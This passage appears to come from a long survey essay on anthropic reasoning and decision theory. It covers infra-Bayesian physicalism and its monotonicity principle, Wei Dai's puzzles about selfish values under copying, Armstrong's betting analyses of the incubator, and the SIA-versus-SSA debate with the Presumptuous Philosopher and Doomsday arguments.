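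The agent chooses a whole policy. For each policy, it considers only the distributions under which its code acts as the policy prescribes, and finds the highest expected loss among them. It then adopts the policy with the lowest such loss. If its hypothesis assigns each digit of Yudkowsky's logical coin a probability of one half, it will refuse the paperclip bet for the same reason an updateless agent would.

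But it is not updateless in every case. Kosoy and Appel make the agent responsible for its response to a history only if the universe has also run its code on every earlier part of that history. Otherwise, the agent would have to choose on behalf of copies with false memories, and they argue that an agent can't learn anything if it doesn't trust its memory. They regard this restriction as tentative. It may cause the agent to pass up a policy whose benefits come only through copies with false memories. Simulations by a predictor can also distort a selfish agent's choice. When Omega simulates the agent being asked for $100, the universe runs the agent's code on that input, so the simulated loss can count as a real one.

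A hypothesis on which the agent's code never runs gives every policy the same loss, so it has no influence on the choice. The agent's existence therefore counts as evidence, as it does under SIA, but the number of identical copies does not. Suppose the two people in the incubator have exactly the same experiences throughout, and each wants money for herself. If they buy a coupon for x, they gain 1 − x on tails, which the theory counts once, and lose x on heads. They will therefore pay up to 50 cents, like Armstrong's averaging altruist. An agent that wants to count identical copies has to do so indirectly. Kosoy and Appel suggest that an agent could value diamonds by caring about programs that simulate physical processes involving diamonds, and it could presumably value the number of people in the same way.

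### The monotonicity principle

The bridge transform can establish that the universe runs a program, but never that it doesn't. Kosoy and Appel explain that a closer look at the world might always reveal small features that depend on further computations. They didn't want more detailed information to add possibilities to the agent's beliefs, so the agent must allow from the start that any program might be running.

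Since the agent judges by the worst case, this affects what it can value. Suppose one program amounts to a person in agony, with a loss of 10, and another to a person enjoying herself, with a loss of −10. If neither is known to be running, the agent has to consider, for each program, both that it runs and that it doesn't, and use the possibility with the higher loss.

| Program | Loss if it doesn't run | Loss if it runs | Loss the agent uses if it isn't known to run | Loss the agent uses if it is known to run |
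|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agony | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Enjoyment | 0 | −10 | 0 | −10 |

Ensuring that the enjoyment happens improves the agent's position by 10. The agony makes no difference, because the agent was already assuming the worst. So the losses that guide its choices can never increase when more computations run, which is called the monotonicity principle. It implies that no outcome is worse than the destruction of everything the agent cares about, and that adding a separate world, however miserable, never makes things worse. For a selfish agent, nothing is worse than death, and an extra copy never does harm.

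Kosoy and Appel propose a loss function for selfish agents that meets this condition. The agent's loss is the lowest loss among all the histories that its code experiences, assuming the worst continuation for any history that breaks off. If one copy has a loss of 2 and another has a loss of 9, the agent's loss is 2. Reducing the second copy's loss to 3 changes nothing, because only the best-off copy counts. Kosoy and Appel call this function somewhat arbitrary, but the principle behind it follows from the transform.

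People can easily imagine lives and worlds that are worse than nothing. In a review of the theory a year after its publication, Kosoy called this the strongest objection and said every solution she knew of required accepting something philosophically strange.

### Ways out of monotonicity

In a 2023 comment on *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Kosoy listed three possible solutions. One was to find a different bridge transform that doesn't imply the principle. She would not have been surprised if one existed, since she had no proof that the original was the only suitable transform. But she warned that if the new transform allowed any loss function, questions about anthropics would become questions about preferences again.

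Another option is to accept that humans are not physicalist agents. A human might instead treat her own observations as basic and learn from experience which copies she tends to turn out to be, even if physics doesn't determine this. Kosoy suspects that such an agent would come to believe it lives in a simulation, and might then start acting like a physicalist agent by bargaining with its simulators.

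The remaining solution is to accept the principle, hold that only one's best-off copies count, and deny that experiences worse than death matter or even exist. Kosoy doesn't like this solution but has not ruled it out. The original post had also suggested a milder way to reconcile the principle with people's preferences. Nobody can be certain that death is the end, so an agent that gives some probability to an afterlife can rank death above the worst possible outcome. This explains why a person might prefer death to agony, but it does less to explain why she would object to creating a separate world full of suffering.

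*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* takes the first of these routes, using mathematics that its acknowledgements credit to Kosoy. It defines a "conservative" bridge transform, which starts with the distributions in the original transform's output on which as little as possible is running, then adds what the second condition requires. The agent can now believe that a program is not running, so it can treat agony as worse than nothing and try to prevent it.

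Kosoy and Appel had mentioned a similar remedy and expected it to interfere with learning. The new conservative transform does lose a property they wanted, that narrowing a hypothesis never adds possibilities. Suppose there is only one possible physical state and the agent has no idea whether a program prints 1 or 2. Under the transform, the agent is certain that nothing physical depends on the program. If it then narrows its hypothesis to the program printing 1, it becomes certain that the universe runs the program.

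Kosoy's warning about preferences also applies here. The revised theory allows many kinds of loss function for a selfish agent with several copies, so the agent can add up their losses or average them, the same choice that Armstrong's altruists faced. The theory still counts identical experiences once, which oddly makes an agent that adds sensitive to the colour of the walls. In the incubator with identical rooms, such an agent pays up to 50 cents for the coupon. If the machine instead paints the rooms red and blue in random order, a person created alone is equally likely to see either colour. On tails, the two people's experiences now differ and both gains count, so the agent pays up to 67 cents, even though the colours have nothing to do with the coin. Titelbaum's coloured papers have a similar effect, but they change what a double halfer believes rather than how many gains an agent counts.

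Other parts of the theory are also unfinished. The original version assumed classical physics. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* extends it to quantum mechanics but describes the framework as "still somewhat tentative". According to *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, the largest gap is now that there is no theory of how these agents learn. Nobody has proved how well such an agent would do compared with one that knew the truth from the start. Nobody has found a list of requirements that only one bridge transform satisfies, either.

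Unlike UDASSA, infra-Bayesian physicalism includes a decision rule as well as a form of prior. The agent compares whole policies, so waking in a green room gives it no reason to abandon its plan, and it lacks the usual motive for rewriting its decision rule. But no one has proved that it would always choose to keep its code. Kosoy conjectures that all sufficiently advanced minds converge on something like this theory, though *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* gives a reason to expect any convergence to be slow. A highly intelligent agent that treats its own observations as basic gives physicalism a very low prior probability and would need a lot of data to accept it, and a physicalist agent is equally reluctant to adopt the other view. Dai, who did not study the mathematics in detail, told Kosoy that new problems usually appear when a philosophical solution seems close.

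## Whether selfish values survive copying

Kosoy and Appel's agents cannot prefer one identical copy to another, but most people seem to care about themselves in particular. A preference that refers to "me", "here" or "now" is called an indexical value. Two identical copies can both want "the most pleasure for me" and still disagree about which outcome is best. Armstrong compares them to two nationalists who both believe in "my country right or wrong" but live in different countries.

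Wei Dai gives an example in the comments on his post *Where do selfish values come from?* You are an egoist, and someone is about to copy you. One of the copies will choose between one unit of pleasure for herself and two units for the other copy. Before the copying, you think of both copies as your future selves, so you hope the chooser will give the two units away. But she will be an egoist too, so she will take the one unit. You therefore have a reason to become some other kind of agent before you are copied.

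This conflict doesn't depend on any disputed probability. There are two copies whatever happens, so SSA and SIA give the same probabilities. The copy who chooses knew all along that one copy would choose and what the options would be, and has since learned only that she is the one choosing. EDT doesn't remove the conflict either. In the twins' problem, an evidential agent presses Give because her sister's choice matches her own, but here the other copy makes no choice.

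Selfishness also brings back the conflict in the green rooms. Beforehand, accepting the joint bet costs each copy $1 on average. But only copies in red rooms lose money, so a selfish copy who wakes in a green room wants the bet accepted. This happens even if she refuses to update and her credence in heads stays at 50%, because whom she cares about has changed.

### Three designs for a selfish agent

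Dai considers three ways to build a selfish agent:

- A perception-based agent values its own experiences. Dai's example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses the universal prior to predict what it will perceive and chooses the acts that it expects to bring the most reward.
- A fixed-description agent has unchanging preferences about the world as a whole, as in UDT. Its designer includes a description detailed enough to pick out the agent.
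- A narrowing agent also has preferences about the world, but they change. It starts out caring about everyone, and each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who has not made the same observation.

In the pleasure case, a perception-based chooser and a narrowing chooser both take the one unit. The narrowing chooser cares about both copies as long as they have the same history, but she stops caring about the other one when she learns that she is the chooser. Neither kind of agent is reflectively consistent. Dai points out that both also refuse to pay in the counterfactual mugging, though beforehand they would have wanted to be agents who pay.

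Some commenters doubted that AIXI belongs in this argument. AIXI is not computable, but it considers only computable worlds, so none of its hypotheses can contain AIXI itself or a copy of it. Its choice when facing Omega may therefore depend on how one translates the problem into its terms. The pleasure case avoids this difficulty because it applies to any egoist who values only her own experiences.

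A fixed-description agent is reflectively consistent. If its description fits both copies, the chooser gives the two units away, as planned. If the description fits only the copy who wakes in room 1, the agent favours that copy before the copying, and both copies favour her afterwards. If the copy in room 2 has to choose, she gives the two units away because she attaches no value to her own pleasure. These values are not what people usually mean by selfishness.

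A commenter on Dai's later list of open problems similarly proposed that every copy serve the interests of the original. The commenter conceded that this works only when it is clear who the original is, which it would not be if a person divided symmetrically in two.

Dai thinks the fixed-description design doesn't fit humans, because nobody is born with a detailed description of herself in her brain. One commenter replied that a pointer would be enough. A computer can store the disk address where some data begins. The address leads to the right data as long as it stays on that computer, even if someone moves the whole machine. In the same way, a brain could value "the person whose brain this is" without storing any facts about that person.

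This is a plausible account of everyday selfishness, but it fails when the agent is copied. If someone duplicates the computer and the data on the two disks later differs, the same number points to different things on each. Likewise, each copy's pointer picks out a different person, which is what caused the disagreement.

### Freezing, rewinding or keeping the rule

Dai suspects that humans are perception-based or narrowing agents, or that they were before they changed themselves into fixed-description agents. He asks what someone should do if she notices that her selfishness is inconsistent.

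On the theories Dai discusses, an AI judges its decision rule by that same rule. A narrowing AI would therefore freeze its values and become a fixed-description agent that permanently wants whatever it wants now. Humans have other options because they judge themselves by something Dai calls "normativity" or "philosophy", which he finds mysterious. Someone might decide that her values should never have changed in response to observations, and restore her earlier ones. Or she might keep her inconsistent rule, perhaps because she values having a way of deciding that doesn't feel too alien.

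The effect of freezing her values depends on when she does it. If she freezes them before the copying, they will cover both copies, since both share all her observations up to that point, and the chooser will give the two units away. If the chooser freezes her values after learning her role, she makes her preference for the one unit permanent. DiGiovanni's agents had the same problem with their priors, since the bets they would accept depended on when they stopped updating.

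A commenter later suggested that a selfish person who had failed to bind herself in time could still become updateless from that moment on, by adopting fixed preferences that counted only the copies in her present situation. Dai saw nothing wrong with this, but he replied that she would no longer be selfish in the indexical sense. She would be selfish in a different and perhaps alien way, so she might want to think for much longer before committing herself. Without some technology for self-modification, she probably couldn't make the commitment binding anyway.

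Rewinding has no obvious stopping point. If the chooser goes back one observation, she cares about both copies again and gives the two units away. If she goes back further, she also cares about people whose lives diverged from hers long ago. If she goes back to before her first observation, when she cared about everyone, she is no longer selfish.

That last step assumes that humans start with universal concern, and they may not. Dai gave his narrowing agent that starting point only to have a concrete example. One commenter, drawing on developmental psychology, argued that infants must first form the concept of a person. They then learn concern for themselves and for others at different rates, depending on how strongly other people's emotions affect them. If this is right, someone who rewound her values to before she learned this concern would care about nobody.

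Another commenter suggested treating the narrowing as learning. The agent would want what is good for a certain person without yet knowing who that is, and it would learn more from each observation. Its values would never change, so it would have no reason to freeze them. The commenter noted that this more or less turns the narrowing agent into a fixed-description one.

However, this doesn't work for copies. Before the copying, you would presumably give each copy an even chance of being the person you care about. But you know that the chooser will conclude she is that person, and the other copy will conclude the same about herself. Neither can have learned this from evidence, because each would have reached the same conclusion whichever of them was right.

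People today lose little by keeping their inconsistent rule, since nobody copies them. An agent that expected to face such choices often would lose more, because each time its copies would get one unit of pleasure between them when they could have had two.

### Physical and psychological selfishness

Armstrong tries to work out what a selfish agent would pay for the coupon in the incubator. He argues that even a selfish agent has to value some future version of herself, or she could not be said to make decisions. He takes two answers to the question of which versions she values from theories of personal identity.

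The machine can create two people, Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, who are identical except for these labels. On heads it creates one of them, with equal chances, and on tails it creates both. A physically selfish Beauty cares only about herself, and is indifferent to what happens in a world where she doesn't exist. A psychologically selfish Beauty also doesn't care about Snow White when they both exist. But if only Snow White exists, Beauty values her as she would value herself, because they have the same psychology.

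The table shows how much Beauty values each result if everyone buys the coupon, which costs x and pays $1 on tails.

| World | Prior probability | Total altruist | Averaging altruist | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Beauty exists | 1/4 | −x | −x | −x | −x |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | −x | −x | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 2 − 2x | 1 − x | 1 − x | 1 − x |

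For a physically selfish Beauty, buying is worth 1/4 × (−x) + 1/4 × 0 + 1/2 × (1 − x), or 1/2 − 3x/4, so she pays up to about 67 cents. For a psychologically selfish Beauty, it is worth 1/4 × (−x) + 1/4 × (−x) + 1/2 × (1 − x), or 1/2 − x, so she pays up to 50 cents. Both assign the same probabilities to the coin, and neither cares about a coexisting copy. They pay different prices because only the psychologically selfish Beauty counts the loss in a world where just the other copy exists.

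The psychologically selfish column is the same as the averaging altruist's. The physically selfish Beauty will pay up to the same price as the total altruist, but her expected gain is half as large. Armstrong notes that this difference in gain matters for people with mixed motives. Someone who gives equal weight to psychological selfishness and total altruism will pay up to 60 cents. If she replaces the altruism with physical selfishness, she will pay only up to 57.

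These prices depend on the copies deciding together, even though on tails each cares only about herself. For this assumption, Armstrong relies on his principle of irrelevant inside details, which he suggests thinking of as a deal among selfish agents.

In *Anthropic Decision Theory IV* (2011), Armstrong recognized only one kind of selfishness. He treated a selfish Beauty as equivalent to an averaging altruist, who pays up to 50 cents. Two LessWrong users, Beluga and lackofcheese, later argued that she should pay up to 67 cents. In a 2014 post on selfishness in UDT, Armstrong accepted their argument but also kept his earlier one, concluding that each was right for a different set of values.

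Armstrong reasoned that ordinary selfishness is only a partial set of preferences. It covers what a person wants when she has a single future self, and both kinds of selfishness match it in that case. They differ only in cases that the ordinary concept never had to cover. For example, a psychologically selfish person would happily use a teleporter that scans her, builds a copy elsewhere and destroys the original, whereas a physically selfish person might refuse. Armstrong thinks it is pointless to argue about which of them is really selfish. He would also work out a useful concept of identity from what people value, which reverses the usual order of explanation.

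A commenter objected that agreement on familiar cases doesn't make every extension of a concept equally good. People who have seen only sparrows, crows and pigeons may disagree about whether a penguin is a bird, but one answer could still be best. The objection is reasonable, but nobody in the exchange showed that one kind of selfishness extends the ordinary concept better than the other.

Some ways of extending it are incoherent, though. lackofcheese described an agent who averages over everyone who might be her, given what she knows. Before she learns her name, she will pay up to 50 cents for the coupon. If she learns that she is Beauty, she stops caring about the world in which only Snow White exists and will pay up to 67 cents. Her limit also rises to 67 cents if she learns that she is Snow White. So before learning her name she turns down the coupon at 60 cents, even though she knows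 she would buy it at that price after learning either name. Armstrong replied that no consistent set of preferences about worlds produces this pattern. His psychologically selfish Beauty avoids it because she still cares about the world in which only Snow White exists after learning that she is Beauty.

### A hundred people and a coin

Dai had already found a similar fault in Armstrong's early treatment of selfishness. He asked what a selfish Beauty in the incubator should do if someone tells her that she is in room 1 and offers her, for x dollars, a ticket that pays $1 on heads. Armstrong worked out two answers. Before she knows her room, she considers a policy of buying the ticket if she is in room 1. On heads she would gain 1 − x. On tails there is an even chance that she is in room 2 and pays nothing, so she would lose x/2 on average. The policy is worthwhile at any price below 67 cents.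 But once she knows that she is in room 1, she would lose all of x on tails, so she will pay at most 50 cents.

Armstrong accepted that selfish agents have trouble with commitments. In his view, telling Beauty her room changes what she values as well as what she knows. At 60 cents, she would commit to buying the ticket and then wish she could back out.

Dai's other example has no copies. Someone brings in 100 people from the street, tosses a coin, tells 99 of them how it landed and tells the remaining one the opposite. If you are one of them, care only about yourself and hear "heads", the obvious answer is that you should pay up to 99 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads. Dai argued that Armstrong's method gives only 50 cents.

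Armstrong answered that an averaging altruist would consider all 100 people. If everyone who hears "heads" buys the ticket for x, 99 people gain 1 − x each on heads and one person loses x on tails, so buying is worthwhile at any price below 99 cents. But Dai pointed out that Armstrong's method had a selfish agent average only over the people who might be her, here those who heard "heads". They gain an average of 1 − x on heads and lose an average of x on tails, so the most she will pay is 50 cents.

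He added that such an agent changes her betting odds only when her evidence rules out a possible world entirely. If the universe is infinite and everything that can happen does happen somewhere, no evidence will do this, so she will never learn anything that affects her bets. Armstrong's preliminary response was that anyone who considers only the people who heard "heads" must take into account that hearing it is much more likely if the coin landed heads. The two then moved their discussion to a private chat.

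A selfish person of either kind in Armstrong's later table can decide what to do in this case, because each of the 100 people exists however the coin lands and she cares about the same individual throughout. If she plans to buy on hearing "heads", she has a 99% chance of gaining 1 − x if the coin lands heads and a 1% chance of losing x if it lands tails. So she will pay up to 99 cents, and she can work this out from the prior without updating.

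The trouble in Dai's example arises because the agent both cares about fewer people after each observation and averages the gains over those who remain. An agent who narrowed her concern in the same way but added up the gains would count 99 people on heads and one on tails, so she would also pay up to 99 cents. She would still take the one unit in the pleasure case.

### Agreement among copies

Armstrong concludes from these difficulties that selfishness is an unstable concept, because agents who can change their own definition of it will want to. In the 2014 post, he described a causal agent who values all her future selves but no other copies. If someone is about to duplicate her, she wants the duplicates to cooperate. But if they inherit her values unchanged, each will care only about her own future selves, and they will be rivals. So to make them cooperate, she has to give them different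 values from her own.

This argument gives her a reason to make her copies care about one another, but she and her copies could remain as selfish as before towards everyone else. Armstrong also admits that the argument doesn't apply to one extreme form of selfishness, in which an agent regards itself at each moment as a new person and places no value on any of the others. Such an agent would soon die, but by its own standards it would have no reason to change.

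Kosoy compares selfishness among copies to inconsistent time discounting. Suppose someone divides a reward's value by one plus the number of days she has to wait for it. She prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 to her. But she prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because they are worth about $3.44 and $3.23 to her. When the thirtieth day comes, she will prefer the $100. As *agents can get stuck in self distrusting equilibria* recounts, Strotz found in 1955 that an agent avoids such reversals only by discounting exponentially, reducing a reward's value by the same factor for each day of delay. Experiments have repeatedly found that animals, including humans, don't discount this way.

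Kosoy sees both cases as disagreements between copies of one agent, which exist either at different times or side by side. This may describe human psychology accurately, but she thinks rational agents should be able to settle the disagreement by negotiating among themselves until they act as one coherent agent. Since it always makes sense to commit in advance to caring about your copies, she regards not doing so as a failure of rationality.

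*Multiple Selves in Intertemporal Choice*, by Jamison and Wegener, gives some support for treating the two cases alike. It proposes that people process their future selves in the brain as separate persons, much as economists' models represent them. If so, choices over time are strategic interactions between several agents, and people already have some experience of bargaining with versions of themselves.

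But negotiation works only if each side has something to offer. If both copies faced Dai's choice, they could agree to give, and each would get two units instead of one. In the original case, only one copy has a choice, and once she knows this, the other has nothing to offer her. They would have to agree before either knew her role. Kosoy's advice is therefore good for someone who has not yet been copied. It is less persuasive to a chooser who learns of the arrangement only after the copying, since she can say, like Omega's victim, that she never made the commitment.

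One participant in the discussion of Dai's open problems imagined a much earlier agreement. An agent has just woken up and has observed nothing, and its utility function is in a sealed envelope. Before opening the envelope, it can commit to cooperating with every other agent that ever wakes in the same position. The commitment would later stop it from killing another such agent to steal five dollars, which Dai had suggested updateless agents might do if they could get away with it. For humans, though, this is another form of rewinding. We already know what we want when we consider such an agreement, so someone would have to persuade us to reason as if we did not.

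Dai does not assume that selfishness should disappear. He thinks humans seem to have indexical values, but he knows of no theory that accommodates them. UDT rules them out. CDT allows them, but a CDT agent who could modify herself would have an incentive to give up both CDT and those values. This may mean that the theories are incomplete or that the values are a mistake.

A commenter on his original post suggested a version of the second possibility, in which people don't have selfish values but unconsciously assume that other people's experiences are less real than their own. Selfishness would then be a false belief that they could correct. The commenter doubted that neuroscience alone could decide between these descriptions, because choosing which findings count as evidence of someone's "true" values already involves a moral judgment.

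## What an agent may still believe about the size of its world

An updateless agent can decide how to bet without a credence about how many copies of it exist. But people who wonder whether the universe contains many observers or only a few often have no bet to place, and they usually assume that the answer doesn't depend on what they value. SSA and SIA each give them an answer. Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority*, argues that SIA is better than SSA, and that the choice between them has important implications for the size of humanity's future and perhaps of the universe.

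### Two extreme conclusions

The best-known objection to SIA is Bostrom's Presumptuous Philosopher. In this thought experiment, two cosmological theories fit the evidence equally well. One implies that the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and the other that it contains a trillion times as many. Physicists are about to run a cheap experiment to decide between them when a philosopher who follows SIA tells them it is unnecessary because her own existence already makes the larger universe a trillion times as probable as the smaller one.

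The experiment would hardly affect her view. A result that favoured the smaller universe by a thousand to one would still leave her odds at a billion to one for the larger, and a second, equally strong result would leave them at a million to one. As Neal notes, the chance that the experimenters made a mistake or committed fraud is much greater than one in a trillion, so she can attribute almost any contrary result to error or fraud.

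The extra observers count only if, for all she knows, she might be one of them. Armstrong points out that the effect disappears if each universe contains exactly one such philosopher. She is then a trillion times as likely to exist in the larger universe, but an observer there is a trillion times less likely to be her. The problem therefore arises only if the larger universe also contains a trillion times as many people with her evidence.

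SSA leads to an equally surprising conclusion about the future, known as the Doomsday argument. John Leslie developed it and credited it to the physicist Brandon Carter. Suppose you think humanity will either die out after 200 billion people have lived or survive until 200 trillion have. Based on risks such as war and disease, you give early extinction a probability of 10%. Exactly one person has your evidence in either case, so under SSA, with all humans in the reference class, you divide the probability of each future by the number of people in it. This multiplies the odds of early extinction by a thousand, from 1:9 to 1,000:9, which raises its probability from 10% to about 99%.

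Under SIA, only the number of people with your evidence matters. That number is one in both futures, so your estimate stays at 10%. A different reference class can have the same effect under SSA. If the class also includes a quintillion observers of other species, who exist whatever happens to humanity, the total number of observers is almost the same in both futures and your estimate stays at about 10%. Neal considers the argument absurd mainly because its conclusion depends on the reference class. He thinks the choice of class reflects an ethical judgement, if it reflects anything, and so should not influence what anyone believes about the world.

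### Presumptuous answers from both rules

Carlsmith thinks we should consider accepting the philosopher's conclusion. He argues that people who use SSA must be just as presumptuous in other cases. His example is the jacket case, which Burock also discussed. If a coin lands heads, only one person is created, in a red jacket. If it lands tails, a million people in blue jackets are created as well. Each person wakes in the dark, and then someone turns on the lights. The table gives the red-jacketed person's credence in heads.

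| What she knows | SSA, all people in the class | SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about her jacket | 1/2 | About 1 in a million |
| Her jacket is red | All but about 1 in a million | 1/2 |

The Presumptuous Philosopher is a version of the first row, and the Doomsday argument is a version of the second. A small change to the cosmological case reverses which rule makes someone confident before the experiment. Suppose both theories put Earth at the centre of a sphere of space. The larger sphere contains a trillion times as many observers, but those far from Earth can tell that they are not at the centre. Someone who follows SIA waits for the experiment, because none of the extra observers could be her. Someone who follows SSA and includes the distant observers in her reference class thinks the experiment is unnecessary, because she is already almost certain that the sphere is the smaller one.

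Carlsmith considers SSA's extreme answers worse because they conflict with known chances. In one of his examples, a boulder is rolling towards a puppy, with a one in a million chance of swerving. The only person in the world has a button that creates a trillion more people, and she resolves to press it unless the boulder swerves. Under SSA, she multiplies the chance of a collision by about one in a trillion, her share of the resulting population, and so should believe at odds of a million to one that the puppy will live.

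SIA gives her no such confidence, since only one person has her evidence either way. But she can get a similar result under SIA by making copies who share her present state of mind, as Finnveden's lottery buyer did. In Carlsmith's milder version, the copies wake in sealed rooms, so the woman expects nothing unusual until she enters such a room herself. Finnveden's scheme works from the start, so it is harder to claim that only SSA has this fault.

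With the minimal reference class, a follower of SSA avoids all these conclusions. She gives equal credence to the two cosmologies, 10% to early extinction, and low credence to the puppy. However, if the universe is so large that each possible experimental reading is obtained by someone by accident, she learns nothing from experiments, just as she learns nothing from waking in a green room. Each theory implies that someone has her evidence, so no reading favours one theory over another.

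Carlsmith compares the philosopher's conclusion to the "repugnant conclusion" in population ethics, that a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than a smaller population of excellent lives. Some people accept that conclusion because it follows from a simple theory and the alternatives seem worse. The philosopher also reasons as a thirder does, but with larger numbers. If Beauty would wake a trillion times on tails, a thirder should favor tails at odds of a trillion to one. This comparison supports the philosopher's conclusion for anyone already sure that 1/3 is right, but a halfer can take it as an argument against 1/3.

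### Cosmology as a bet

In anthropic decision theory, the philosopher decides what to bet rather than what to believe. Suppose the smaller universe contains one philosopher with her evidence and the larger contains a trillion. Each can pay x dollars for a coupon that pays $1 if the universe is the larger one. A total altruist weighs a gain of 1 − x dollars for each of a trillion philosophers in the larger universe against a loss of x dollars for one in the smaller, so she will pay almost the full dollar. An averaging altruist will pay up to 50 cents.

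Armstrong does not consider the total altruist's bet presumptuous. She accepts long odds because so many people would share the winnings, which is no stranger than any other bet with a small chance of an enormous gain. He also says that a selfish philosopher would bet at even odds, but by his own treatment of Beauty, this is true only if she is psychologically selfish. A physically selfish philosopher does not care what happens in a small universe where someone else exists in her place. If she could have been any of the trillion, she will accept the same long odds as the total altruist.

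The Doomsday argument can also be expressed as a choice between bets. An averaging altruist can choose one of two coupons, each with a 90% chance of paying her $1. The first pays if humanity survives until 200 trillion people have lived, and the second pays if some unrelated event happens. A dollar for one person raises the average by less when there are more people. In units of one dollar divided by 200 trillion people, the first coupon is worth 0.9. The second can also pay in the smaller population, where a dollar raises the average a thousand times as much, so it is worth 0.9 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 1,000), or about 91.

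The averaging altruist therefore values the second coupon about 101 times as highly as the first. Someone who follows SSA and cares only about her chance of winning would prefer it by the same factor, because she believes humanity has less than a 1% chance of surviving. The averaging altruist doesn't need to believe this. Armstrong calls the averaging altruist's apparent fear of doom a quirk of her preferences, since a total altruist values the two coupons equally. He concludes that nobody has reason to fear extinction more than the ordinary evidence warrants.

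This does not help a person who only wants to know which universe she is in. She might try to turn her curiosity into a decision by penalising errors. Suppose every philosopher states a probability p that the universe is the larger one, and her penalty is the squared difference between p and the truth (1 if it is larger, 0 if not). If there are M philosophers in the larger universe, the expected total penalty is

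1/2 × p² + 1/2 × M(1 − p)²,

which is lowest when p is M/(M + 1), the answer under SIA. The expected average penalty is lowest when p is 1/2, the answer under SSA with only the philosophers in the class. To choose between them she has to decide whether to add up the errors or average them, and nothing in her wish to know the truth tells her which. Armstrong regards this as a sign that probability is the wrong tool here. But the universe is still one size or the other, and she still doesn't know what to expect the physicists to find.

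### Credences that change predictably

In a later post, *Paradoxes in all anthropic probabilities*, Armstrong argues that every rule for anthropic credences violates some basic requirement on probabilities. One of the rules he criticizes is full non-indexical conditioning (FNC), Neal's alternative to SSA and SIA. Under FNC, an agent conditions on the fact that someone exists with all her memories, including the most trivial, but not on the fact that she is that person. She needs no reference class.

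FNC usually agrees with SIA. If each observer has a tiny chance e of having exactly your memories, the chance that at least one of n observers has them is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ, which is very close to ne. Worlds therefore gain probability in proportion to how many observers they contain. This result depends on including the trivial details of your memories, because they make e tiny. In one of Neal's examples, between one and twenty people take part in an experiment, with each number equally likely, and each participant tosses a coin three times. You get heads, tails, tails. If you conditioned only on the fact that someone got this sequence, you would favour twenty participants over one by a factor of about seven. Neal thinks the right factor is twenty, because you were twenty times as likely to be recruited, and conditioning on your full memories gives almost exactly that factor.

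Neal would accept the Presumptuous Philosopher's reasoning if the theories disagreed about how densely observers occur in a universe of a given size. If the theories disagree about the size of the universe, he thinks no clear conclusion follows. He restricts his discussion to universes that are unlikely to contain two observers with exactly the same memories.

In Armstrong's example, a coin toss creates ten identical copies of you on heads and a thousand on tails. Each copy then hears its own random series of high and low tones and learns nothing about the others.

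| Tones heard | Chance on heads that some copy heard this series | Chance on tails | Credence in tails under FNC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.27 | Almost 1 | 79% |
| 10 | 0.0097 | 0.62 | 98% |
| 20 | 0.0000095 | 0.00095 | 99% |

Her credence rises the same way whichever tones she hears. She knows this at the start, so she violates conservation of expected evidence. Under SIA, her credence would stay at 99%.

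A commenter replied that the trouble disappears if an agent who uses FNC also decides for all the copies who still match her exactly. Suppose she wants to maximise the copies' total money, and someone offers each of them a coupon that pays $1 on tails. At first her credence in tails is 50%, but she counts a thousand purchases on tails and ten on heads. After ten tones, her credence is 98%, and she expects about 1.6 matching copies on tails and one on heads. Multiplying credence by the number of purchases favours tails by about 100 to 1 both times, so she always pays up to 99 cents. This is a good defence of her bets, but it does not explain why her credence should be 50% now when she knows it will soon be 98%.

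SIA has the same fault in a different case. Someone has tossed a coin and will duplicate you, immediately on tails or after a minute on heads, and put the duplicate in a separate room. During that minute there are two people with your evidence on tails and one on heads, so your credence in tails is 2/3. Afterwards there are two either way, so your credence returns to 1/2, and you can predict both changes in advance.

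Another commenter defended this by comparing the two worlds to two apartments. Each apartment contains one copy of you, and you think you are equally likely to be in either. Someone then adds a second identical copy to the first apartment. You have observed nothing new, but two of the three copies are now in the first apartment, so your credence in being there should rise to 2/3. The comparison is convincing if both worlds exist, as they do in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. If only one exists, a halfer can deny that people in the other world should count.

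Another defence is that conservation applies only to someone who keeps all her information, and after the duplication she no longer knows that she is not a duplicate. Armstrong answered that the duplicates remember everything and can put themselves in their past self's position. The commenter replied that a duplicate can't be sure she has a past self. This reply identifies information she has lost, but it is not obvious why losing it should change her opinion about a coin.

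SSA makes credences about the past depend on present decisions, as with the woman whose credence in heads rose from 1/2 to 100/101 when she resolved to make 99 copies of herself if the coin landed tails. One defender of SSA found this unremarkable, because if you stretch your arm ten minutes from now, you will learn that the past was such that it led you to stretch it. But past events influence whether you stretch your arm, whereas the coin doesn't influence what the woman resolves to do. Anyone who accepts her reasoning has to accept that an act can be evidence about a past event even when neither affects the other and they have no common cause.

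### A proof in place of examples

*Simplifying the anthropic impossibility result* derives a contradiction that does not depend on any one rule. On Sunday Beauty goes to sleep, and someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she wakes on Monday in room 1. If it lands tails, she wakes as two copies, one in room 1 and one in room 2. On Tuesday each copy learns her room number. Nobody loses any memories.

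On Sunday there is only one Beauty, so her credence in heads should be 1/2. On Tuesday, at most one person in each world has any given evidence, so ordinary conditioning applies again. Her credence in heads should then be 1/2 if she is in room 1 and 0 if she is in room 2. By the law of total probability, Sunday's credence should be the average of these two, weighted by the chance of seeing each room number. That average is 1/2 only if Beauty has no chance of seeing room 2, but on tails one copy does see it.

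Under SIA, Beauty breaks the law between Sunday and Monday, when her credence in heads falls to 1/3. Under SSA, she can obey it, but she must then be 2/3 confident of heads when she finds herself in room 1. If she instead applied SIA to whole life histories, the three possible histories would have equal weight, and her credence in heads on Sunday would be only 1/3, even though the coin is fair and has not yet been tossed.

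A critic in the comments rejected the proof's premise that exactly one of the statements "I will see room 1" and "I will see room 2" will come true. On tails, Beauty has two successors, so both statements come true in a sense. The critic thinks she can have credences about the world and about where and when she now is, without a credence about which successor she will become. Those credences are enough for asking how big the universe is, but limiting herself to them means giving up the ordinary practice of expecting one future experience rather than another.

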